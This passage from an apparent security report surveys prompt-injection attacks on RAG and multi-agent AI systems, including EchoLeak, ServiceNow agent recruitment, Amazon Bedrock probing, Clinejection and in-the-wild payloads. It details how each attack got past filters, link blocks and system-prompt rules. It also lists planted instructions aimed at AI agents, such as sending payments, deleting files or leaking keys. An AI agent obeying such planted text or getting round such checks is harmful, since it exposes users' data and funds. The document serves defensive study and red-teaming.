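None of these tests covers a system in which agents pass work to one another, and only one includes a search that could miss the attacker's text.

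| Test | How the attacker's text reaches the model | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo and the PIPETTE tests | At a set place in the data that a tool returns | One |
| LLMail-Inject, Levels 1 and 2 | Always among the most recent emails | One |
| LLMail-Inject, Levels 3 and 4 | Through a search by topic | One |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | Typed by the user or placed in outside data | One |
| Gray Swan, 2026 | At a marked place in a prepared conversation | One |

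Nasr and colleagues also studied defences for individual models. Most of these tests therefore measure how often a model follows injected text it has already received, not whether a retriever would find that text or whether one agent would pass it on to another.

The Agent-in-the-Middle attacker and the one Jia and colleagues trained both adapted to systems with several agents, but neither test had hundreds of people looking for different ways in. A company could run a small contest like LLMail-Inject on a copy of its own system, using the platform the organisers have published. It would need to replace the platform's single assistant with its own retriever and agents, and tell participants after each attempt how far their text got.

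## Flaws demonstrated in commercial products

Security researchers also attack commercial products. To succeed, they have to get past a product's search, its filters, the model's training and any block on outgoing data. Most laboratory tests and contests include only some of these obstacles.

A demonstration proves that an attack worked from start to finish against one configuration of the product on a particular date. It doesn't show how many customers use that configuration or how often the attack works, since researchers seldom publish failed attempts. The vendor has often blocked the attack by the time the finding is published.

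### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is a RAG system that answers employees' questions from their organisation's emails, files and chats. Its store includes the user's mailbox, so anyone who can email an employee can add text to it. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of a security start-up, found that a single email could make Copilot send internal data to an outsider. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

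The attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask, so the team wrote a long email with many sections. The team presented each section as a guide to a different everyday topic, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and put the same instructions in each. Once the system cuts such an email into chunks, a question about any of these topics can retrieve the instructions. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying".

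Aim's team also considered altering the text itself, much as Chang and colleagues did with their trigger fragments. They found that randomly changing characters could cut the similarity between a text and its altered copy to 0.7 with one of OpenAI's embedding models, so many altered copies might spread across the vector space. But they didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, or whether it searched by vectors at all, and they didn't need to know either to use the topic headings. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often.

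The email also had to get the model to obey. It told the reader to take the most sensitive information available and put it into a web address. Copilot had no way to send email, so the stolen data had to leave inside that address when something opened it. Four safeguards stood in the way:

| Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
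| Removal of outside links from answers | The filter missed an alternative way of writing links in Markdown, the formatting language of the answers |
| A list of sites from which the Copilot page may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address passed to it |
| References to the sources of an answer | The email asked the reader not to mention it, for compliance reasons |

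A link would have required the user to click, so the team had Copilot write an image instead, which a browser loads automatically. The attacker's server was not on the list of approved sites, so the team looked for an approved site that would forward the request to it. A SharePoint service did so only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, but a Teams service did so without an invitation.

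"Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to click on anything, but they still have to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic case study based largely on Aim's account, includes occasional use of Copilot in its threat model. The attack could take only what was in the model's context then, such as the chat history and the documents fetched for the question, but an attacker could wait for a question that brought sensitive data into the context.

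Accounts differ on how new this attack was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. "Weaponized" goes too far, because nobody is known to have stolen a real customer's data with it. Willison, in a note on Ravia's article, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes a narrower, more defensible claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at a hostile page or could take only very restricted data, while this one had neither limitation.

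The two blocks on outgoing data were the kind of defence that Microsoft prefers. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. Microsoft says it assumes some injections will succeed and tries to block their effects, as it did when Johann Rehberger reported an earlier data theft through Markdown images. But a rule guarantees protection only against the attacks it covers, and in EchoLeak, one rule left out a way of writing links, while the other approved a service that forwarded requests to unapproved sites.

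### The score, the fix and the customers

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the public record, contains two severity scores out of 10. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 (critical), and the US standards institute NIST gave it 7.5 (high). Both agree that an attacker needed no account and no action by the user. Microsoft's score is higher because it judged that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component and could alter data slightly. Aim went further and called the result a "complete compromise" of Copilot's data integrity, although the attack mainly discloses data.

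Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, said that Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. He considered this a very long time for such a flaw and attributed it partly to the time needed to find the right teams and explain a new kind of vulnerability to them. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May, before the public announcement on 11 June. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

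According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips alternative links and embedded images from outside content, which blocks the known route for leaking data but doesn't prevent prompt injection. They also recommend tagging outside text and keeping it separate from internal documents in the prompt, but they don't test either measure.

Microsoft said in its advisory that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that he had no evidence that any customer had been targeted. The quoted statements don't explain how Microsoft checked, but the company was well placed to do so because the final version of the attack would have sent the stolen data through its own Teams service.

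The number of organisations at risk is harder to establish. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's *EchoLeak* notes on its question-and-answer page that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore outside emails, which should have kept the attacker's email out of retrieval. Gruss blamed the default configuration for leaving most organisations exposed. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral, but nobody has published how many had changed the default.

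### A support ticket that recruited a second agent

Companies use ServiceNow's cloud platform to handle support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share a task through a feature called agent discovery. In 2025, Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at AppOmni, showed how text in a ticket could exploit this feature.

Costello used two ready-made ServiceNow agents. One reads and categorises tickets, and the other can read, create and change records. Only an administrator had access to the agents. Costello also created a low-level account that could submit tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. From that account, he submitted a ticket containing instructions for any agent that read it. The agent was to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into the submitted one before continuing, and if it couldn't do that alone, to look for other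 agents that could.

The attack worked when the administrator asked for help with the ticket. The categorising agent couldn't change records, so the system brought in the agent that could. This second agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where the low-level account could read it. Both agents had the administrator's rights because the administrator had started the task.

As in OMNI-LEAK's copying attack, nothing left the platform, so blocking email wouldn't have helped. In further tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where the platform could send email, to mail out the contents of records. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. Costello doesn't report how many attempts failed.

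Agents can discover each other when the chosen language model supports discovery, the agents belong to the same team, and each agent is marked as discoverable. All three conditions hold by default, and the platform automatically groups agents published to the same channel into a team. The attack also depends on tools that run without anyone's approval. AppOmni doesn't list this among the defaults, and the setting that makes all of an agent's tools run without approval is off by default. The default settings therefore make the recruitment possible, but they may not be enough for the whole attack.

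### Was it a bug or a setting?

When Costello reported the behaviour, ServiceNow replied that the system was operating "as designed", according to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*. ServiceNow updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, crediting Costello and AppOmni. In early 2026, discovery was still on by default.

ServiceNow has a reasonable case. It sells agents that specialise and call on one another, and its access controls worked as intended. Costello himself says that customers control every setting the attack relied on. The company warned customers directly, and they can require approval for powerful tools or put agents into separate teams. There was also no faulty line of code to replace, since an agent that reads tickets has to take some notice of their contents.

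Costello doesn't dispute much of this. The Hacker News (2025) quotes him calling the finding alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI". He objects to agent discovery being on by default and wants ServiceNow to turn it off until a customer asks for it. Most users, and even administrators, don't know that the components behind it exist, so few can have chosen to accept the risk.

His position on the default seems stronger. An opt-in would leave the feature available to anyone who wants it, whereas changing the documentation protects only customers who read it and act on it. Costello overstates his case on the remedy. He told AdExchanger that the only fix was to put a person in the loop, but his own write-up also recommends putting agents in separate teams. In his main demonstration, that would have kept the categorising agent from reaching the one that changed records, without requiring a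 person to approve each step. Microsoft's AI Red Team found that human approval can also fail.

David C's rule about privileges would address the cause, but it would also interfere with many legitimate requests, as in OMNI-LEAK.

### Amazon Bedrock with its protections off and on

*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports on a test of Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents. The team tested a public sample application from Amazon for managing household energy. It had a supervisor agent and three specialist agents for consumption forecasts, solar panels and peak loads, all running on Amazon's Nova Premier model. The attacker was an ordinary user of the chatbot, so this was direct injection.

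Bedrock can arrange such agents in two ways. In one, the supervisor handles every request. In the other, a router sends simple requests straight to a specialist and leaves only complicated ones to the supervisor. An attacker who wants to reach a particular specialist has to know which arrangement is in use. Unit 42 worked in four stages:

1. It sent a message that would produce one answer if the supervisor handled it and another if a router did. The message relied on names that appear in Bedrock's standard prompts.
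2. It asked for an overview of what the whole team could do. No single specialist could answer that, so the request reached the supervisor in either arrangement.
3. It addressed a specialist. Under a supervisor, the message asked for its text to be passed on unchanged. Under a router, mentioning the specialist's subject was enough.
4. It made the specialist describe its instructions, list its tools or use one of them.

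The supervisor's prompt included an instruction not to disclose information about its agents or tools. The supervisor refused to give their names but described their functions in general terms, which was enough for the next stage. Liang and colleagues mapped their targets in a similar way. In the last stage, the solar-panel agent opened a support ticket, in the attacker's own words, asking for a refund and free credits. The log proves that the tool ran with that text. Whether any money would have been paid depends on who or what processes the ticket, and can't be determined from the sample application.

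Unit 42 ran these attacks with two of Bedrock's protections switched off. One is a pre-processing step that classifies each request before the agents see it, and the other is a filter called a Guardrail, which can look for injected instructions. Every attack failed when the Guardrail's check for prompt attacks was on. Unit 42 found no flaw in Bedrock itself, and confirmed with Amazon's security team that the pre-processing step also blocks the attacks when properly configured.

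The Guardrail stopped Unit 42's attacks, whereas the ServiceNow attack worked even with the protection on. This difference may be due to the attacks as well as the filters. Unit 42's messages referred to internal tools and tags that an ordinary customer would never mention, while Costello's ticket made its requests in ordinary language. Unit 42 also doesn't report rewriting its attacks after the Guardrail stopped them, so its result is a good reason to turn the Guardrail on but weak evidence that it would stop someone who kept trying.

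In work published in October 2025, Unit 42 also attacked sessions between agents that use the A2A protocol. A malicious outside agent, called for help by a user's agent, sends it extra instructions or questions during the session, a technique Unit 42 named agent session smuggling. In the demonstrations, a malicious research assistant got a financial assistant to reveal its instructions and tools, and then to buy shares the user hadn't asked for. The attack works only if the user's agent connects to a malicious agent, and a signed agent card doesn't rule that out.

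### Disclosures in 2026

Early in 2026, Costello's team published a second ServiceNow flaw, called BodySnatcher. According to AdExchanger, a feature automatically linked accounts, so an attacker could impersonate someone just by knowing their email address. Like the agent in *Agents of Chaos* that trusted a display name, the feature failed to verify identity properly. Now Assist runs agents with the rights of whoever starts the task, so an attacker impersonating an administrator would presumably be able to run agents with administrator rights.

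ServiceNow fixed BodySnatcher quickly. Treating the two findings differently makes sense if the test is whether the software worked as its makers intended, since BodySnatcher let an email address work as a password, which no one would intend. That distinction is less reassuring for customers, because both flaws could expose the same records.

Copilot has had more disclosure flaws since EchoLeak. Microsoft's advisory on CVE-2026-42824 describes a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network, almost the same description it gave EchoLeak. A second advisory, *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, covers a flaw of the same general type. Microsoft has fully mitigated both flaws and says it publishes such notices for transparency.

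The descriptions are too brief to show whether either flaw began with a planted email or needed the user to do anything, so a red team can't build a test from them as it could from Ravia's account. They do show that fixing EchoLeak's particular route didn't end this type of problem in Copilot.

### NVIDIA's six months of assessments

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* (July 2026) summarises six months of assessments by the company's AI Red Team, which makes it a better guide to common weaknesses than single disclosures. The agents ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time, and most were connected to a chat service. When the team could exploit an agent, it typically found the same four problems.

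Missing access control was the most common flaw. Several agents held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network. The testers could misuse those credentials through the agent and often copy them for use elsewhere. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. NVIDIA recommends restricting each agent to named users and giving it no more rights than the person using it.

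Other agents had tools that could run arbitrary code. A command-line tool is convenient because it replaces dozens of specialised ones. Many owners add a second model to reject dangerous commands, but that model has to allow ordinary development work, such as installing packages and running tests. If the attacker controls the package or the test, the permitted command runs the attacker's code. A tool that only writes files can also let an attacker run code, since another program may later execute a startup or configuration file that the agent has changed. NVIDIA advises owners to avoid command-line tools where possible, and otherwise to use a short list of permitted commands, an isolated environment and a workspace from which nothing can run.

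Open outbound network access let the testers send data out or connect directly to the machine running the agent. Where the owner had restricted access, they had to do everything by talking to the agent. That was slower and less reliable, because they had to get past output filters and restart sessions when the agent began to refuse. NVIDIA recommends blocking all outgoing connections by default and allowing only the addresses the agent needs.

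The fourth problem was that secrets were kept in plain text. Developers often pass passwords and access tokens to a program as environment variables, which needn't be saved to disk. This is sensible if only the developer's own code runs there, but an agent that can run commands can print the variables. The testers also found tokens in code repositories, configuration files and command histories. Even when the network was closed, they could get an agent to reveal secrets in the chat, a little at a time. NVIDIA therefore advises owners to keep secrets in a separate manager and give agents short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, revoked as soon as the task ends.

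Many owners had relied on a system prompt forbidding risky behaviour, sometimes with another model checking the inputs or outputs. Testers could often defeat these measures by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system. One agent wrote and ran a program that gave the testers remote control of its environment. NVIDIA concludes that the main controls should be outside the model, where no conversation can change them.

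That advice only partly fits EchoLeak and the ServiceNow case. Giving an agent the rights of its user stops an unauthorised colleague, but in both attacks the agent already had exactly the victim's rights, and the attacker used them by planting text. A list of permitted addresses that included the Teams service would also have failed against EchoLeak. Owners should therefore check whether any permitted site forwards requests, and whether an agent can write anywhere that an outsider can read.

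NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents it assessed or how many it exploited. "Most common" refers only to the exploitable agents, so the list can help a reader decide what to check first, but it doesn't show how likely a given company's agent is to have any of these problems.

### Discoverers with products to sell

Most of these findings come from companies that sell a defence. Aim offered guardrails against the type of attack it had found, and its research team now belongs to the network-security company Cato. AppOmni (2025) launched AgentGuard, a product for protecting ServiceNow's agents, on 19 November 2025, the same month the press covered Costello's finding. Unit 42's article promotes Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS, and NVIDIA suggests its own OpenShell alongside Docker for isolating agents.

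There is little reason to doubt that the attacks worked. Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour that Costello reported, and Amazon's security team worked with Unit 42. The claims about remedies have much less evidence behind them. Aim says its guardrails protect all agents and RAG applications from this type of attack, and AppOmni says AgentGuard prevents prompt injection, but neither write-up reports a test of the product, let alone one against an adaptive attacker. Unit 42 found that a customer could stop the demonstrated attacks with protections Amazon already supplies, which is more persuasive because it runs against the interest of Unit 42's employer.

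Commercial interest also affects which results become public. A security company gains attention by breaking a well-known product and very little by reporting that it failed to break one. The number of disclosures therefore doesn't show what share of products is vulnerable, and a product may have no published flaws because nobody has seriously tested it.

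## Attacks observed outside exercises

Unlike researchers and contestants, criminals have no reason to publish the attacks that work. Most of what outsiders know about real attackers comes from text on public web pages. This text shows that someone tried to instruct an AI system, but not that any system followed the instructions. A few victims have also described what happened to them.

### Google's search of a web archive

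In *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google searched Common Crawl for prompt injections. Common Crawl is a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. It includes blogs, forums and comments but little social media, because it skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling.

Google's team first searched for well-known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most matches were harmless, and many came from articles and papers about prompt injection. The team then used Gemini to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fit the surrounding text, and people reviewed the results.

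Most of the remaining injections fell into six groups. Some were pranks, such as a hidden request to change the assistant's tone, and some asked AI summaries to add helpful context. Others promoted a business or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. The other two groups, which Google labelled malicious, were attempts to steal data and attempts to make an agent delete the files on its user's machine. The data-theft group was small, and Google's example was plainly a site author's experiment. Google saw few signs of the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025.

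The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of injections or the share that was malicious, so the rise could be from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for snapshot size. A snapshot of three billion pages is 50% larger than one of two billion, and that difference alone could produce a rise of this size.

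### How many injections, and how many were malicious?

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of the same archive's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They checked 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in every 124,000 pages searched. Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts (roughly, websites).

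Site operators placed 80.6% of these injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that people post on someone else's platform, such as job advertisements, and 1.8% were in comments and other user posts.

Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections from two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387, then sorted them all by aim. Some injections had more than one aim.

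| Aim | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The share counted as malicious depends almost entirely on the definition. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption, promotion and theft as offensive, and these make up as much as 68% of the total. Counting only theft and the 157 attempts to inject commands, such as one to delete a database, lowers the share to about 1%. Most of the difference comes from requests for random numbers or other junk, which a site owner might use to spoil the work of a bot that copies the site.

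The injections were also concentrated on a few sites. Four of the ten most widespread templates each appeared on a single host, across 359 to 548 pages. If Google counted pages, one site owner editing a template could have caused much of the reported rise. Many injections were also old. Of the pages the Internet Archive had copied a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

To see whether the injections worked, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received every page in four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the page had been reduced to plain text, and 8% for small models reading plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the formatting that would show a model that a passage was hidden from human readers. This matters for RAG because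 developers often strip web pages to plain text before indexing them. The models had no tools, so the test didn't measure whether an agent would have sent data anywhere.

### Forcepoint's ten payloads

Also in April 2026, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described injections that the security company Forcepoint had found on ten live websites.

| Aim | Sites | What the text asked an agent to do |
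|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 2 | Send $5,000 through PayPal; make a donation through a payment link |
| Deletion | 1 | Delete a directory that may hold backups |
| Theft of keys | 1 | Send a secret API key, which gives a program access to a service |
| Suppressed answers | 2 | Refuse to discuss the page |
| Promotion | 2 | Send users to the site; credit its author and suggest hiring him |
| Access to an admin page | 1 | Open the page as part of a supposed security assessment |
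| Altered output | 1 | Change what the assistant writes |

Sewani identifies no victim and doesn't report that any agent obeyed, so the article's conclusion that in every case "a real-world action executes" describes what would happen if an attack worked.

Several of the ten look like jokes or puzzles. One of the two texts meant to suppress answers contains a request for a poem about corn instead, and the other is labeled "AI funnies". The text requesting an API key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. The admin page appears to be on the same site as the injection, so that text could be a trap for bots. The payment requests are harder to dismiss, but they would work only on an agent that could spend money without asking its user.

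Sewani also takes shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling. But site owners can copy a famous phrase from one another, and Khodayari and colleagues saw no evidence of coordination even though 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections in their study.

Press coverage made stronger claims than either April study. Freestone (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat*, wrote that Google and Forcepoint had reported attacks being executed against production systems, but Google had concluded that it was mostly seeing individual site authors running experiments or pranks.

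### A scam page written for an AI reviewer

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code contained 24 attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the scam. Some used invisible text, and others used encoded text or several languages. A script assembled some of the instructions after the page loaded, to evade scanners that read only the original code.

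This is good evidence that a fraudster thought injection was worth the effort, but Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a deployed ad checker. Unit 42 also rates severity by what the attacker wanted, so it gives a hidden request to delete a database its top rating, "critical", without reporting that any system carried it out.

### Has an injection caused a confirmed leak?

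As of December 2026, no well-documented public case appears to exist of a real attacker using injection to make a deployed RAG or multi-agent system leak data. Nobody keeps a complete register, so a less publicised case may exist. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers. *The Devil is in the Context* (November 2026), which classifies injection attacks, also describes its six public cases as demonstrations against real systems.

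The closest documented case involves Cline, an AI coding tool. Its developers used an agent to sort the bug reports that people filed on GitHub. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, showed how anyone with a GitHub account could exploit this agent:

1. The attacker files a bug report with an instruction in its title, which the system copies into the agent's prompt.
2. The agent, which has broad privileges, follows the instruction.
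3. The attacker uses this access to tamper with GitHub's cache, a store of files that later automated jobs reuse.
4. The job that publishes Cline's nightly versions loads the altered files and exposes its publishing tokens, which also work for the main product.

Khan publicly disclosed the flaw on 9 February 2026, and the maintainers removed the vulnerable job the same day. On 17 February, someone used a compromised token to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw. Rizwan confirmed this in *Post-mortem* (2026) on Cline's site. According to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), people downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times in eight hours. Fewer than 4,000 machines may have been affected, because one machine can download a package more than once.

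The altered release is beyond doubt, but the evidence that the token was stolen through an injection is more circumstantial. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* uses public GitHub records to show that an account named "glthub-actions", with an "l" in place of the first "i", had opened and closed a series of test reports by 31 January. In a statement collected by the AI Incident Database, Khan says he tested only on a copy of Cline's project, so the reports were apparently someone else's. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) dates the exploitation to eight days after Khan's disclosure. The vulnerable job was gone by then, so if the attacker used the injection, they must have stolen the token earlier, and the token still worked.

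Cline's system was a single agent reading public bug reports, and it exposed a credential, not documents from a knowledge base. Still, a real attacker probably used a prompt injection as the first step in a serious break-in. Most of the remaining steps exploited ordinary weaknesses in how the project built and published its software.

### McKinsey's platform and an old database flaw

A RAG system can also be exposed without prompt injection. Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, answers questions using decades of the firm's documents. In February 2026, the security company CodeWall used an autonomous hacking agent to attack it. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, the agent found 22 entry points that required no login and used SQL injection to gain full read and write access to the database. The injection worked because Lilli's software put field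 names from incoming requests directly into database commands.

CodeWall said 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files were accessible. McKinsey closed the entry points within a day of the report. It then said its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that CodeWall or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data or confidential client information.

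Both statements could be true, because CodeWall's figures describe what an attacker could reach, while McKinsey's statement describes what its investigators found someone had accessed. McKinsey's denial is also limited to client information. CodeWall says, in a passage quoted by The Stack, that its agent read individual employees' search histories, which the denial wouldn't necessarily cover. *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* promotes CodeWall's testing service, so the company had a reason to stress the largest numbers.

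The security director Rajat Rai told The Stack that the flaw in Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform, "wasn't an AI vulnerability at its core", and pointed out that the database held 95 system prompts that an intruder could change. The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* makes the same point. An attacker who rewrites the system prompt can influence every answer without planting a document or getting past a retriever. A red team that tested Lilli only through its chat window would have missed the flaw.

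### Why the counts are both too low and too high

Public evidence misses many attacks because the best records are private. Only the company that runs an agent, and perhaps its suppliers, can see what the agent read and did, and some companies don't keep full logs. Users seldom notice attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of the injections they studied were invisible to a person visiting the page, and an injection can also tell the model not to mention it. Privacy law may require a company to report a breach of personal data, but companies have no general duty to publish an attempted injection or explain how a leak of business documents began.

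Web scans are also poorly suited to finding attacks on a particular company. An attacker who wants text in an internal knowledge base would probably send an email, file a ticket or upload a document, none of which Common Crawl collects. Scans can also miss injections on public pages, because a site can show them only to AI agents. Searches for known English phrases miss injections that are in other languages, in images or encoded, including some versions of the injection on the scam page that Unit 42 found. Both Google and Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their searches were incomplete.

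Counting payloads exaggerates the harm. A payload does damage only if an agent reads it, the model follows it, the agent has the necessary tool and nothing blocks the action. A web scan doesn't show whether these conditions are met. It may also count text that isn't an attack. For example, Unit 42's article opens with a directive telling AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not to follow them. Khodayari and colleagues count text as an injection if it matches one of their phrases and works as an instruction to a model, so a notice like this could qualify.

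Incident databases have a similar problem. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, covers flaws in Microsoft Copilot Studio and Salesforce Agentforce. According to its summary, the company Capsule Security discovered the flaws and both vendors then patched them, yet the entry records the flaws as exploited in practice and the harm as real. The AI Incident Database lists "AI" as the main cause of the risk in the McKinsey case. That is defensible because an AI agent carried out the attack, but counting such entries as prompt injections would give the wrong total.

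## How findings are recorded, scored and disclosed

"A prompt injection succeeded" could mean that a model printed a marker string in a test, or that an agent emailed customer records to a stranger. To tell which, readers need to know from the report who attacked, by what route, how often, and what counted as success. The system's owner needs the same details to repeat the attack after a fix.

### What a finding contains

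A usable finding includes the threat model, the entry point and the affected user's permissions. The permissions matter because in both OMNI-LEAK and the ServiceNow attack, the agents acted with the victim's rights, not the attacker's. The finding also needs the system prompt, filters and retriever settings along with the model's name, since changing any of them can change the result. It should include the message trace, which shows what each agent received and sent. Without the trace, the owner might blame the agent that sent an email when the trouble began with the one that paraphrased a hostile instruction.

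For the bachelor's thesis *Automated Red-Teaming Framework for RAG Systems*, Gwerder (2026) built a workflow that links each attack to its evidence, remaining uncertainty, human review and retest. It keeps results from different kinds of test separate so nobody mistakes broad coverage for one large sample.

Here is an invented finding about a manufacturer's purchasing assistant, in which an orchestrator directs a delivery agent, a contract agent and a messaging agent.

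| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | A supplier can obtain competitors' prices through the purchasing assistant |
| Threat model | A supplier with an ordinary portal account wants competitors' prices. It can upload delivery notes, but it can't question the assistant and doesn't know its prompts. |
| Entry point | The remarks field of a delivery note, which the system indexes overnight |
| Affected user | A purchasing officer who may read every supplier's contract and send portal messages |
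| System | Staging copy of 3 June with the injection filter on. The attached file records the model version, system prompts, retriever settings and tools. |
| Attempts | 120 runs (6 delivery notes × 4 ordinary questions × 5 repeats), each from the same saved state |
| Definition of success | A made-up price, planted in another supplier's contract, appears in a message that the attacker's account can open |
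| Result | The retriever returned the note in 84 runs, the contract agent fetched the price in 30, and the price reached the attacker in 21 (17.5%). All 21 successes came from two of the six notes. In 20 runs without a hostile note, nothing leaked. |
| Message trace | The officer asks why a delivery is late. The delivery agent reads the note and reports that the case needs a price comparison. The orchestrator gets the price from the contract agent and passes it to the messaging agent, which posts it to the attacker's account. |
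| Impact | Any supplier could obtain prices that the officer can read, and the officer only has to ask an ordinary question. Ninety days of production logs show no earlier case. |
| Fix | The orchestrator disables the messaging tool in any run that has read supplier text |
| Retest | In the same 120 runs, the contract agent fetched the price in 28 and no message went out. The assistant finished 47 of 50 ordinary jobs, down from 49. |
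| Still open | The agents still follow the planted instruction |

The 17.5% average understates the danger, because the two notes that worked did so in 21 of their 40 runs, and an attacker who found one of them would keep using it. The last row matters because the fix blocked one route for leaking data but did not stop the injection. If someone later gives the assistant another tool that can write to a place suppliers can read, the leak may return.

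The six notes belong in a separate file with restricted access. The finding can include the file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, so whoever runs the retest can confirm the texts are the same.

### Two definitions of a leak

In the OMNI-LEAK tests, Naik and colleagues counted a theft only if the right data reached the right address. If an agent sent the social security numbers to the wrong address, they counted the run as a failed attack, even though the data had left the company.

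LeakDojo's rule, from Zhang and colleagues, depends instead on whether the chatbot's answer reproduces more than half of a chunk. The two rules disagree about some simple invented cases:

| What happens | OMNI-LEAK's rule | LeakDojo's rule |
|---|---|---|
| An agent emails the full salary list to the attacker and gives the user a normal answer | Leak | No leak |
| An agent emails the list to a mistyped address | No leak | No leak |
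| A chatbot recites a page of the public staff handbook | No leak | Leak |
| A chatbot states one person's salary from a long letter | No leak | No leak |

Each rule suits its own study, because Naik and colleagues wanted to measure completed thefts and Zhang and colleagues wanted to measure the copying of a collection. But neither rule would count the last case, which could be the most harmful to the person concerned.

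Even under a single scoring rule, measured leakage can depend on the threshold. When Zhang and colleagues tested o4-mini on the Enron emails, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered leakage from 24.8% to 12.0% for the TGTB attack, but only from 74.8% to 68.6% for the PoR attack. The paper labels these figures as trigger rates, but they match its leakage results. Zhang and colleagues argue that any threshold gives similar results because a model that obeys the copying instruction usually copies whole chunks, which fits the PoR figures but not the TGTB ones. A report that gives leakage at only one threshold should state that threshold.

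Reporting each stage separately avoids much of the problem. In the LLMail-Inject contest, for example, someone worried about any unauthorised email would count every call to the email tool, not only those with the address and content the contest required.

Automated checks also introduce errors. Gwerder found that exact matching and judging by meaning produce different errors, and recommends human review of ambiguous or serious cases. The same project tested a filter that masks secrets in the output. The filter was highly reliable for secrets on its list, but an unlisted control secret often stayed visible. A team that tests only with listed secrets would therefore report an excellent result but learn little about how well the system protects confidential data.

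### What zero successes prove

Suppose each run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no success in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

For 500 clean runs, the limit is about 0.6%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

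Each set of 500 runs in the OMNI-LEAK tests used ten attack texts 50 times each, so the runs weren't independent. If the model recognises a text as hostile once, it will probably recognise it in most of the other 49 runs. A standard correction replaces *n* with an effective number of runs,

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of runs per text, here 50, and *ρ* measures how alike the results for one text are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

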